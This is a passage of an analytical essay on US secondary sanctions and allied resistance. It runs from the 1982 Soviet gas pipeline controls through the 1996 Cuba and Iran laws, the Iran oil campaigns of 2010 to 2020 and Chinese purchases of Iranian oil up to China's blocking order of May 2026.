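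Hardt and Gold (1982), in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for the US Congress, describe how other suppliers could replace American ones. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique made GE's rotor under licence and already had a Soviet order. Japan let Komatsu go ahead with a sale of pipe-laying machines similar to those the American company Caterpillar could no longer supply.

On 18 June 1982, Reagan extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. One provision covered foreign goods derived directly from American technical data or produced by plants based on such data. It resembled the later foreign direct product rule but required a further link, such as royalties paid to an American company or a promise to follow US export rules. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that American technology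 licences had been required to include such a promise since the early 1950s. Alsthom's managers argued that their licence restricted only the resale of GE's technology, and that the United States could not change the terms afterwards.

The European Community (1982), the EU's forerunner, formally protested that goods and technology have no nationality, the same objection critics now raise against the foreign direct product rule. It also pointed out that the United States had its own law against foreign boycotts, meant to stop other governments from using American companies in this way.

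### Orders to deliver

European governments then ordered their companies to ignore the controls. In July, France told its pipeline suppliers to honour their contracts. In early August, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to give the same order to four companies, including John Brown.

Dresser France had a contract for 21 compressors. Its parent company in Dallas told it to stop work, but the French government requisitioned its services under a 1959 law. In late August, a freighter left Le Havre with the first three compressors, and the US Commerce Department immediately barred Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a state-owned French contractor, from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

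That was the harshest penalty of the dispute. Within about a week, four senior officials advised Reagan to soften it, and Treasury Secretary Donald Regan announced that future penalties would cover only oil and gas equipment and technology. The Commerce Department later narrowed the order against Dresser France to the same items.

| Company | Shipment that led to the penalty | Date of penalty | Scope of US export ban |
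|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | 3 compressors | Late August 1982 | Everything, later only oil and gas items |
| Nuovo Pignone | 2 compressors | 6 September | Oil and gas items |
| John Brown | 6 turbines | 9 September | Oil and gas items |
| AEG-Kanis | 2 turbines | 5 October | Oil and gas items |

The government orders probably changed what some of these companies did. The CIA judged in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) that most of the suppliers would have obeyed the United States if their own governments had not intervened. Alsthom, for example, had worked with GE for 20 years, and its Soviet order was worth $60 million, less than 3 percent of its annual sales.

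John Brown was in a much worse position. Cancelling its contract would have cost it about $250 million, almost the entire net worth of its parent company. But its turbine business relied wholly on GE parts, so an American ban could also have bankrupted it. A company that faces ruin either way has little reason to comply unless it is almost certain that the country imposing the sanctions will punish it. The CIA thought John Brown would have shipped its turbines even without an order from the British government.

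Companies that obeyed the United States could also lose in court. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground during searches for oil and gas. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the June controls, but the District Court at The Hague ordered it to do so.

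The court found no basis in international law for the United States to control the sale. American ownership was not enough, because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands and a Dutch–American treaty treated such companies as Dutch. The court also held that the embargo served foreign policy, not national security, and that selling non-American goods to the Soviet Union did not have the direct and unlawful effects inside the United States that might have justified control. The ruling bound only the parties, but it showed other subsidiaries that an American embargo might not excuse a broken contract.

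### What the United States received in return

Reagan lifted both the December and the June controls on 13 November 1982. In his radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen existing controls on strategic exports, and to work towards common policies on export credit. The French government announced the same day that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of the New York Times.

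Reagan's officials knew that little in the agreement was firm. At a meeting four days earlier, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger described the text as basically "an agreement to consider an agreement", according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982). He made an exception for the pause in new gas contracts, but one ally was already seeking an assurance that deals under discussion would not count as new. The United States made no concession on the law, and its negotiator kept a joint study of extraterritorial rules out of the agreement.

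Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to lift the controls before the Soviet Union finished the pipeline, because its completion would make their failure obvious. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige argued that the controls were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. He also warned that keeping only the December controls would give GE's rotor business to Alsthom.

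The controls probably delayed the pipeline somewhat but did not stop the gas deliveries. The administration predicted a delay of up to two years, and the CIA expected about one year, with the new line reaching nearly full volume in 1987. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, thought a significant delay unlikely. Because the controls on foreign companies lasted less than five months, the delay was probably at the shorter end of this range. Gas under the new contracts began to reach Western Europe in 1984, as planned, but older pipelines had spare capacity, so the new line may still have been late. The Soviet Union hurried its own large turbine into production and reported in September 1982 that a Leningrad factory had assembled the first one.

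### The Cuba and Iran laws of 1996

Fourteen years later, Congress passed two laws that again set the United States against its allies. The first was the Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity Act, usually called Helms-Burton after its sponsors, which became law soon after Cuban fighter jets shot down two unarmed planes with Americans on board. It targeted foreign companies that used property the Cuban government had seized from Americans. Title III let the former owners sue those companies in US courts. Title IV barred the companies' executives from the United States, along with their spouses and young children. The president could suspend the right to sue for six months at a time but could not waive the visa ban.

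The *Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996* (U.S. Congress, 1996), or ILSA, penalised foreigners who invested $40 million or more within a year in either country's oil and gas. The threshold for Iran later fell to $20 million for companies from countries that had not adopted their own measures. The president had to impose at least two of six penalties, which included bans on US export licences, on large loans from American banks and on sales to the US government. The six did not include freezing a company's assets or closing a bank's correspondent accounts. The president could waive the penalties for all companies from a country that took substantial measures against Iran, or for a single company if the national interest required it.

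The EU answered in November 1996 with a blocking statute, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), which it revived in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The statute forbade European companies to comply with the listed American laws, "actively or by deliberate omission", and left member states to set the penalties. A company could ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. The ban was hard to enforce against a company that dropped a Cuban project, because the company could always say that the project no longer looked profitable.

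The statute also barred European courts from recognising American judgments under these laws and gave companies a right to recover their losses. Suppose an American sugar company won $50 million in a Florida court from a Spanish hotel group for using land in Cuba that the sugar company once owned. The Spanish group could sue in Spain for the same sum plus legal costs, and a court could order the sale of the American company's European assets. This right deterred lawsuits under Helms-Burton, but it offered much less protection against the Iran law, because there the US government would cause the loss, and governments are generally immune from such claims.

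The EU also challenged Helms-Burton at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO would probably have had to decide whether the United States could justify the law on national security grounds, and a ruling for either side could have damaged the organization. In April 1997, the two sides agreed to suspend the case while they negotiated, and it ended without a ruling.

### South Pars and the 1998 settlement

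In September 1997, the French oil company Total announced a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field with Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia. The companies planned to invest $2 billion, 50 times the original threshold in the Iran law, and the project would roughly double Iran's gas output. President Clinton wrote to the French and Russian presidents, and American officials visited Paris, Moscow and Kuala Lumpur, but no company withdrew.

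The White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Background Officials* (1998) explained why penalties would not have changed this. Total had sold almost all its American assets before it formally announced the contract. Gazprom had given up a $750 million credit line from the US Export-Import Bank, the only leverage the United States had over it, and Petronas had no significant business in America. In the simple formula, V(sender) was close to zero for all three.

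On 18 May 1998, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright found that the investment broke the American law but waived the penalties. She said that similar oil and gas projects by other EU companies could expect the same treatment as long as Europe kept cooperating against weapons proliferation and terrorism. This promise did not cover pipelines across Iran. In return, the EU agreed to tighten its export controls and give priority to the risk of weapons proliferation in Iran, and its member states would ratify all 11 international conventions on terrorism. A speaker at a House International Relations Committee hearing complained that the administration had in effect granted a blanket waiver.

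The settlement on Cuba was more conditional. The EU agreed to bar investment in property that any government illegally seized in future, and to deny official support, such as investment insurance, for projects on property Cuba had already taken illegally. These terms would take effect only once Congress had given the Clinton administration power to waive the visa ban, which the administration agreed to request. Congress never did so, and the official text of the U.S. Congress' *Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity (LIBERTAD) Act of 1996* (1996) still carries a note that the law has not been amended. The United States therefore never received the promised restrictions on investment in Cuba, although European oil companies got their protection in Iran at once.

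### Resistance, leverage and reluctance

These disputes are usually taken to show that such measures fail when allies resist, and the pipeline dispute supports that view best. If the CIA was right, then without an order from the French government, Alsthom would have refused to deliver its rotors, and the Soviet Union would have lost the most likely replacement for GE's.

But the United States still had leverage when it gave way. Weinberger told the November meeting that Alsthom would need at least two years to replace GE, and John Brown could not fill its other orders without American parts. Reagan's officials softened the penalties and then dropped them, partly because American companies were losing business under the controls. Weinberger also believed that the allies would not have changed their position at all without the harm the controls had caused. He had a motive to believe this because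 he wanted to keep some of the controls, but the allies' refusal to agree on a common policy at earlier summits gives his view some support.

Weak American leverage explains more at South Pars. The EU's blocking statute did not cover Petronas or Gazprom, yet both went ahead with the project. The Indonesian company Bakrie, which also lacked that protection, withdrew from another Iranian project under American pressure, although the State Department's *Report to the Congress, Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* acknowledged that the Asian financial crisis had contributed. If the law was the reason Total sold its American assets, the sale suggests that the company took the threat seriously enough to reduce its exposure.

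The United States also promised to spare other EU companies. Weak leverage cannot explain that promise, because a European oil company with refineries in Texas, for example, would have had a great deal to lose from sanctions. The State Department's reasons included the risk of retaliation against American firms and the need for European help in Iraq, Bosnia and Kosovo.

American reluctance to punish allies is clearest under Helms-Burton. Clinton first suspended the law's right to sue in the summer of 1996, months before the EU adopted its blocking statute, and had done so four times by May 1998. He could not suspend the visa ban, and his administration applied it to executives of Sherritt, a Canadian mining company. European governments had been protesting before the first suspension, so their resistance may have caused some of the reluctance. Resistance and reluctance are hard to separate,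 because an ally's anger is one of the main reasons not to punish its companies.

None of these disputes tested a threat to cut off dollar payments. Total could sell its American assets before it signed a contract with Iran, but a large European bank could not stop using dollars so easily.

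## Iran, 2010 to 2020: the same penalties with Europe and then against it

In the 2010s, the United States twice threatened to close foreign banks' dollar accounts over their business with Iran, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply both times. The EU backed the first campaign with sanctions of its own, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The EU opposed the second, which began in 2018, and Iran expanded the programme.

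The dispute was about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent. Iran maintained its programme was peaceful. The UN Security Council had demanded that it stop enriching, and by June 2010 had passed four rounds of sanctions.

### From listed banks to the central bank

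President Obama signed CISADA, the Iran sanctions act, in July 2010. Under eCFR rules, a foreign bank risks its US accounts if it knowingly helps Iran acquire weapons of mass destruction or support terrorism. The same applies if it provides significant services to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, or helps anyone under UN financial sanctions against Iran. In the last case, the United States was enforcing measures that the Security Council had already approved.

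Under CISADA, a foreign bank could still pay Iran's central bank for oil, as long as the payment had no link to weapons, terrorism or a listed party. Congress closed this large gap in December 2011 with section 1245 of the annual defence act, *Imposition of Sanctions with Respect to the Financial Sector of Iran*. The section required the president to penalise any foreign bank that knowingly conducted a significant transaction with the central bank. For privately owned banks, the penalties applied to most business from 29 February 2012 and to oil payments from 28 June. Sales of food and medicine remained exempt.

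Removing all of Iran's oil from the market at once could have raised the world price sharply. Congress therefore required the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) to report every two months on the supply and price of oil from other countries. The oil penalties applied only if the president found, in a review every 180 days, that other producers could supply enough for buyers to cut their purchases from Iran significantly.

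### Exceptions for countries that bought less

A country's banks were exempt from the penalties for 180 days if the country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude since the last review. The law states only that a significant reduction includes a fall in price or volume towards a complete halt, without giving a percentage.

Each renewal required another cut, so even modest cuts added up. A country that started at 300,000 barrels a day and bought a fifth less at each review would be buying about 123,000 after four reviews, or roughly two years. A country that had already stopped buying could keep its exception without further cuts.

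The exceptions let the Obama administration keep up the threat of penalties without cutting off the main banks of almost any large buyer of Iranian oil. On 28 June 2012, the day the oil penalties took effect, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that China and Singapore had qualified for exceptions, bringing the total to 20 economies, which she called a clear demonstration to Iran's government (Clinton, 2012, *Statement by Secretary Clinton Regarding Significant Reduction of Iranian Crude Oil Purchases*). In December, nine of them, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey, qualified again after further cuts in their purchases. Ten EU countries kept their exceptions in March 2013 because they had bought no Iranian oil since July 2012 (U.S. State Department, 2013).

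From February 2013, an exception also required the buyer to pay into an account in its own country, an arrangement often called escrow. Iran could use that money only for trade between the two countries, so it lost the use of part of its income even from the oil it could still sell. If Indian refiners bought $10 billion of oil in a year and Iran wanted only $4 billion of Indian goods, the other $6 billion would stay in India, where Iran owned it but could not bring it home or spend it on German machinery.

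### What Europe did itself

European governments went further than the American law required. *Council Decision 2012/35/CFSP*, adopted by the Council of the European Union on 23 January 2012, banned imports of Iranian crude and gave companies until 1 July to complete existing contracts. It froze the Iranian central bank's assets in Europe and barred European companies from financing or insuring purchases and shipments of Iranian oil, wherever the oil was going.

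The insurance ban mattered far beyond Europe because European firms insured most of the world's large tankers. According to the EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013), the ban was "particularly effective" and forced Asian customers to halt imports temporarily. In April 2013, as refineries' own policies came up for renewal, European insurers concluded that they could not cover any refinery that processed Iranian crude. This mainly threatened refiners in South Korea and India. The ban was legally an ordinary primary sanction because it bound only European insurers, but it pressured Asian companies much as the American penalties did.

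The EU also had Iranian banks removed from Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 10,000 financial institutions and companies. A bank without Swift has to arrange international payments in slower and less reliable ways. On 15 March 2012, Swift (2012) announced that an EU decision obliged it to disconnect the Iranian banks under European sanctions, and it did so two days later. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put their number at about 30. The EU's decision was partly prompted by the US Senate, which was considering a bill that would have allowed penalties on Swift, but Swift was obeying the law of its own country when it disconnected the banks.

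### How much the pressure contributed to the 2015 agreement

Iran exported 2.6 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and just under 1.3 million in 2013, according to the EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015). The EU bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, so its embargo directly explains almost half of the loss. Most of the rest came from cuts by other buyers, and the European insurance ban probably caused some of those cuts.

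Iran's oil exports fell most steeply when the measures first took full effect. *2012 Iranian Oil Survey* (Reed, 2012) cites International Energy Agency figures of 930,000 barrels a day for July 2012, against an average of 2.2 million in 2011. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives higher figures, partly because it includes condensate, a very light oil. The EIA estimates that Iran's oil export revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to $69 billion in 2012.

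In November 2013, Iran signed an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped expanding its nuclear programme, and the United States stopped pressing buyers of Iranian oil to make further cuts. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at about 200 kilograms, and it gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to Iranian sites. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, and oil exports recovered to their earlier level.

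The legal scholar Gheibi (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Secondary Sanctions*, calls the agreement the product of secondary sanctions. Successive reports to Congress were more cautious. In May 2013, when exports had already halved, Katzman (2013), in *Iran Sanctions*, judged that the economic damage had not yet compelled Iran's leaders to compromise and that Iran might even be adjusting. After the interim agreement, an updated report credited economic pressure together with the election of a relatively moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, in June 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2015) said only that sanctions had "arguably contributed" to Iran's acceptance of limits.

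Exports fell only a little further between Katzman's report and the interim agreement, so the volume of trade alone cannot explain the agreement's timing. Rouhani's election probably matters more, but it was connected to the sanctions, because he had campaigned on getting them lifted. The United States had also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

In Janeba's game, this concession reduces B, the value to Iran of what it must give up, while the sanctions increase what it loses by refusing. Both changes make an agreement more likely. Their effects cannot be separated in this history, but pressure alone had not stopped the programme. Iran started enriching uranium to 20 percent in February 2010 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, by the time of the interim agreement.

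### The United States leaves the agreement

President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was observing its limits. The EU diplomatic service's *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (EEAS, 2018) gives the timetable for the return of American sanctions, some after 90 days, in August, and the rest after 180, in November. The administration now wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, limit its missiles and end its support for armed groups abroad, which was much more than the 2015 agreement had required.

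Some buyers stopped importing Iranian oil before the oil penalties returned. The EIA (2018) reported that exports fell from about 2.7 million barrels a day in June to 1.9 million in September. France ended its imports in July, while its government was still defending the agreement.

In November, the United States gave eight large importers six-month exemptions. It let the exemptions expire in May 2019 because it now wanted Iran's exports to fall to zero. Peterson and Dunn (2021) estimated in *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* that exports dropped from more than 2.5 million barrels a day in 2017 to less than 0.4 million in 2020.

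The 2020 figure is uncertain because sellers relabelled much of the oil that went to China and tankers switched off their tracking systems. According to *Iran anticipates higher oil exports in 2021 as Biden administration takes charge* (2021), Iran put its exports at about 650,000 barrels a day, while outside estimates ranged from 200,000 to 800,000. Even at the highest estimate, exports had fallen by more than two-thirds, compared with about half in the first campaign. The pandemic reduced demand for oil in 2020, but it does not explain most of the decline. USIP, a US research institute, estimated that exports were already down to 300,000 to 500,000 barrels a day in the last three months of 2019.

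### European companies choose the American market

Total, which had ignored American threats in 1997, returned to the South Pars gas field in 2017 with a new contract. This time it had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States, and American banks took part in over 90 percent of its financing operations. It had spent less than €40 million on the project. Total said it would leave unless the United States gave it a waiver, and it had left by August 2018.

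The shipping company Maersk and the carmakers Peugeot and Daimler also gave up business in Iran. Like Total, most large European companies had far more to lose in the United States than in Iran, and Janeba attributes their departure to the size of the American market.

The EU tried to change this calculation by adding the American Iran laws to its 1996 blocking statute. The update took effect on 7 August 2018, the same day Daimler announced it was dropping its plans. But the penalties for complying with the American laws without the European Commission's permission were small. In Germany, the maximum fine for a company was €500,000.

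Many firms did more than American law required, a practice usually called overcompliance. Food and medicine were exempt from the sanctions, yet European exporters struggled to find banks that would handle the payments. In November 2018, Swift again suspended some Iranian banks, this time without an order from the EU.

### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

A dispute over telephone lines became the main test of the blocking statute. Telekom Deutschland, part of the Deutsche Telekom group, supplied telephone and internet connections to the German offices of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Bank Melli had always paid on time and could not do business in Germany without the connections. The United States reimposed secondary sanctions on the bank on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect, and it did the same to at least four other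 companies with links to Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the Deutsche Telekom group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the normal notice periods ended. Telekom then gave notice again without giving a reason. Bank Melli argued that the only reason was fear of American sanctions. An appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the statute.

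The court ruled on 21 December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract with a listed party without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to comply with American law, the company has to prove another motive. The 1996 statute had been hard to enforce, and this ruling removed much of the difficulty.

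According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a national court may cancel the termination only if this does not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. It must weigh the aims of the statute against the likelihood and size of the loss. It may also count it against the company if the company never asked the Commission for permission to comply.

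A company with a large American business therefore has the best argument for being allowed to drop an Iranian customer, and it is also the company the United States can most easily threaten. The statute better protects Iranian customers whose supplier has little at stake in America, but such a supplier has less reason to drop them.

Few companies sought help under the statute. The Commission received 63 notifications about the effects of American sanctions between August 2018 and March 2021, 28 of which concerned Iran. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2022) observed that European companies forced to choose tended to follow the American rules.

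The European Commission sometimes let companies comply with the American sanctions. In 2020 it authorised Clearstream Banking, which holds securities for investors, to comply with certain American laws for 12 months, and renewed the permission in 2021 and 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023).

The statute has since helped some customers. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* reports that a Frankfurt court ruled in June 2025 for a German national whose bank of more than three decades had closed his accounts soon after the United States listed him in 2020. The court held that the bank owed him compensation.

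### One payment through INSTEX

Britain, France and Germany also tried to create a way to trade with Iran without relying on banks that feared US penalties. In January 2019, they set up a company called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), which seven other European countries later joined.

INSTEX was meant to match debts so that no bank had to send money between Europe and Iran. Suppose a French company sells €500,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian grocer buys €500,000 of Iranian pistachios. The grocer pays the French company in euros, and a partner organisation in Iran arranges for the hospital to pay the pistachio seller in rials.

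The system needs roughly equal trade in both directions. After Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, it sold Iran far more than it bought, so there were too few European importers to pay the European exporters. INSTEX could have covered the difference with a large reserve of euros, but the governments never gave it one.

INSTEX completed a single transaction, in March 2020. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* describes it as a sale of blood treatment medicine worth around €500,000, and GTR's *Europe-Iran trade vehicle completes first transaction* gives a similar figure, about £500,000. At 2011 volumes and $60 a barrel, Iran's oil sales to the EU would have earned that much in less than half an hour.

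INSTEX's ten shareholder states voted to close it in March 2023. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the three founding governments said that Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the Europeans had put no money or long-term credit into the channel.

The Bourse & Bazaar article puts most of the blame on Europe. Its author helped write an early proposal for such a company and so had a stake in the idea, but he or she criticizes both sides. The article describes junior officials who knew little about trade with Iran, and finance ministries and central banks that were reluctant to help weaken American sanctions. Iran's refusal to cooperate probably stopped some sales of medicine, but it cannot explain why a company meant to support billions of euros of trade had so little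 money, or why its first transaction took more than a year.

### Whether the second campaign worked

Supporters of the second campaign can point out that Iran lost most of its oil exports and had less to spend on missiles and armed groups abroad, which the 2015 agreement had not restricted. They can also point out that Iran's nuclear response was gradual. Iran stayed within the agreement's main limits for about a year after the United States left. It began to exceed them in July 2019, two months after the oil exemptions ended, but until the end of 2020 it enriched uranium only to about 4.5 percent. Inspectors kept their wider access throughout.

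Iran took its most serious steps after Trump lost the November 2020 election. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021, ended the inspectors' additional access in February and reached 60 percent in April. Its oil exports had started to rise around the time of the election. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Soaring Oil Exports* attributes the rise to looser American enforcement and greater Chinese demand. On this view, Iran held back from escalating until the pressure eased.

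The dates do not fit this account very well. By November 2020, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was already about 12 times the agreed limit. In December, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent. This began on 4 January 2021, when Trump was still in office. Getting to 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the later steps brought Iran much closer to a bomb than the percentages suggest.

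The campaign also failed by the administration's own standard, because it produced no new agreement. Iran was further inside the limits in May 2018 than at any time afterwards. The United States was still using the same threat in 2026, when the Treasury proposed closing US correspondent accounts to the UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports the Treasury's allegation that the branches had processed about $1.8 billion for companies that may belong to Iran's hidden banking networks.

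Gheibi argues that the second campaign was counterproductive because it punished a country that was meeting its obligations. She expected other states to defy the sanctions and expose them as empty threats. European governments objected, but their companies obeyed, so the trade figures give little support to this part of her argument.

Her other argument is stronger. Companies that have seen sanctions return once will be slow to go back to Iran, which makes any future promise of relief worth less. In the earlier example with B = 6, Iran gains 6 from its nuclear activity and would lose trade worth 9 if both markets closed. If it thinks there is a chance q that relief will last, it gains by giving up the activity only when

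9 × q > 6, so q > 0.67.

Before 2018, Iran might have judged that chance high enough to sign. It had good reason to judge the chance lower after the United States left an agreement that Iran was observing. This simple calculation overstates the problem, because Iran can restart its programme if relief ends, as it did from 2019. But overcompliance makes the problem worse. If frightened companies bring back only half the lost trade, relief is worth 4.5, and Iran should refuse even if relief is certain to last.

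Europe's opposition is only one possible reason the two campaigns had different results. The second campaign also made larger demands and came after the United States had broken its promises under the 2015 agreement, and either might have led Iran to refuse even if Europe had supported the campaign. The split hurt the United States most clearly at the UN. In August 2020, the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted, but Britain, France and Germany rejected its right to do so because it had left the agreement, and the attempt failed. The three governments restored those sanctions themselves in September 2025, by which time Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 percent.

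## Iran's oil trade with China: a third party too large to punish fully, 2012 to 2026

American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports to fewer than 400,000 barrels a day in 2020, but they recovered over the next few years because China kept buying. Hussein (2026), in *Trump just sanctioned a major Chinese oil refinery over Iranian oil*, put China's share of the exports at 80 to 90 percent before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. By then, China's biggest oil companies and banks had largely left the trade, and smaller ones with almost no American business had taken it over.

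### Bank of Kunlun

In July 2012, the United States barred Bank of Kunlun, owned by the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), from holding correspondent accounts at American banks. Kunlun then became the main channel for China's payments for Iranian oil. Because it had already lost access to dollars, the United States could not use the same threat against it again. Larger Chinese banks could turn away Iranian customers, knowing that Kunlun would serve them, and keep their own American accounts safe. The penalty may therefore have concentrated the trade in one bank more than it reduced it.

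In late 2018, shortly before American oil sanctions returned, Kunlun told customers that it would stop handling most Iranian payments. The Treasury could have put the bank on the SDN list, which would have endangered anyone who dealt with it. Kunlun had no dollar accounts to protect, so it most likely gave way because its owner, CNPC, had projects and lenders around the world.

### Small refineries and yuan payments

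When the American exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil expired in May 2019, China's large state refiners stopped buying it openly. They trade oil in dollars and borrow abroad, so sanctions could cost them far more than cheap Iranian oil would save. Private refineries, mostly in Shandong province and called teapots because they started out small, took their place. They sell most of their fuel inside China, and Fortune (2026) describes them as typically less dependent on the US financial system than the state refiners.

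Teapots have thin profit margins, so discounts matter a lot to them. The deals are private, so only traders' estimates of the discount are available. Traders put it at about $10 a barrel below Brent, the main international benchmark, in November 2023, $5 to $6 in early 2024, and roughly $8 to $10 at the end of 2025. A refinery that processes 100,000 barrels a day at a discount of $8 pays about $290 million a year less than it would at the Brent price. The real saving is smaller, because the refinery could buy discounted Russian oil instead.

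The refineries usually pay in yuan through small Chinese banks. The US rules cover these payments too, but no American bank handles a yuan payment between two accounts in China, so the Treasury is less likely to obtain the proof that its April 2026 warning to two Chinese banks depended on. Even with proof, the Treasury has little leverage over a regional bank with no American business.

Yuan payments are less convenient for Iran. It can easily spend yuan on Chinese machinery and consumer goods, much as it could once spend its oil money in India on Indian goods, but it has to convert yuan to pay for most other things. To do so, it has relied on intermediaries and banks in places such as Hong Kong, Dubai and Istanbul, many of which have American accounts they could lose.

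Much of the Iranian oil China buys arrives relabelled as Malaysian. China's customs statistics show more oil coming from Malaysia than Malaysia produces, so they are a poor guide to the trade with Iran. Companies that track tankers put China's purchases from Iran at about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025.

### The first refineries on the sanctions list

The US Treasury had penalised ships and trading companies for years before it sanctioned an independent Chinese refinery, known as a "teapot". On 20 March 2025, it put Shandong Shouguang Luqing Petrochemical on the SDN list, accusing it of buying about $500 million of Iranian oil. It added the refineries Shandong Shengxing, Hebei Xinhai and Shandong Jincheng later that year.

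The law firm Reed Smith thought the listing of Hebei Xinhai sent a particularly strong message because the refinery had full crude import quotas and closer ties to international markets. It thought teapot refineries that deal mainly with other Chinese companies can withstand the sanctions, but that a refinery that needs foreign banks and insurers is hurt more. Reed Smith had also heard that some listed refineries were changing their names and reorganising, presumably because the sanctions were hurting them.

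The sanctions probably hurt those refineries, but China kept buying Iranian oil in large volumes, and the effect on Iran's income was modest. At 1.4 million barrels a day, each extra dollar of discount per barrel costs Iran about $500 million a year. If American pressure widened the discount by $4 a barrel, Iran lost about $2 billion a year on oil worth about $30 billion at $60 a barrel. That estimate may be too high, because Russian sellers were competing for the same refineries and would have pushed prices down anyway.

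### Hengli

After the war began on 28 February 2026, fighting around the Persian Gulf cut off oil and gas shipments and prices soared. The Treasury responded with a one-time waiver that temporarily let buyers take Iranian oil already at sea, which it had been trying to keep off the market. In April, the administration changed course, blockading Iran's shipping and sending the warning letters to banks in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman.

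On 24 April, the Treasury listed the Hengli Petrochemical refinery in the port of Dalian. It can process about 400,000 barrels a day, which makes it one of the largest independent refineries in China. The Treasury also listed nearly 40 ships and their owners or managers. In a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Iran’s Oil Trade Network in China* (2026), the US government described the action as part of a campaign called Economic Fury.

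The Treasury alleged that Hengli had bought billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that the deliveries the Treasury linked to particular tankers came to more than five million barrels, about two weeks' supply for the refinery. Hengli denied ever trading with Iran and said its suppliers had guaranteed that their crude did not come from sanctioned sources. It pays in yuan and has no US assets, according to Caixin Global (2026).

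The listed company's share price still fell by as much as 10 percent. The Hengli group then cut that company's stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100 percent to 5 percent and transferred the rest to Chinese local government bodies. This probably took the trading arm outside the 50 percent ownership rule. Some traders doubted that the change would reassure the companies the trading arm deals with. Those companies could reasonably fear that the Treasury would sanction the trading arm separately.

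Hengli's banks are a more serious problem for the United States and China. Fortune noted that the biggest private refiners have close links with China's major state-owned lenders. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* summarises an alert about teapot refineries that OFAC issued four days after the Hengli listing. OFAC warned that American and foreign banks could face sanctions for facilitating transactions with the listed refineries, and told them to take extra care over oil deals involving refineries in Shandong. If a state bank kept lending to Hengli, the Treasury would have a reason to penalise the bank.

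### China forbids compliance

On 2 May 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce ordered that the American sanctions on Hengli and the four refineries listed in 2025 "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed". This was the ministry's first use of the blocking rules it had issued in January 2021. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also binds foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

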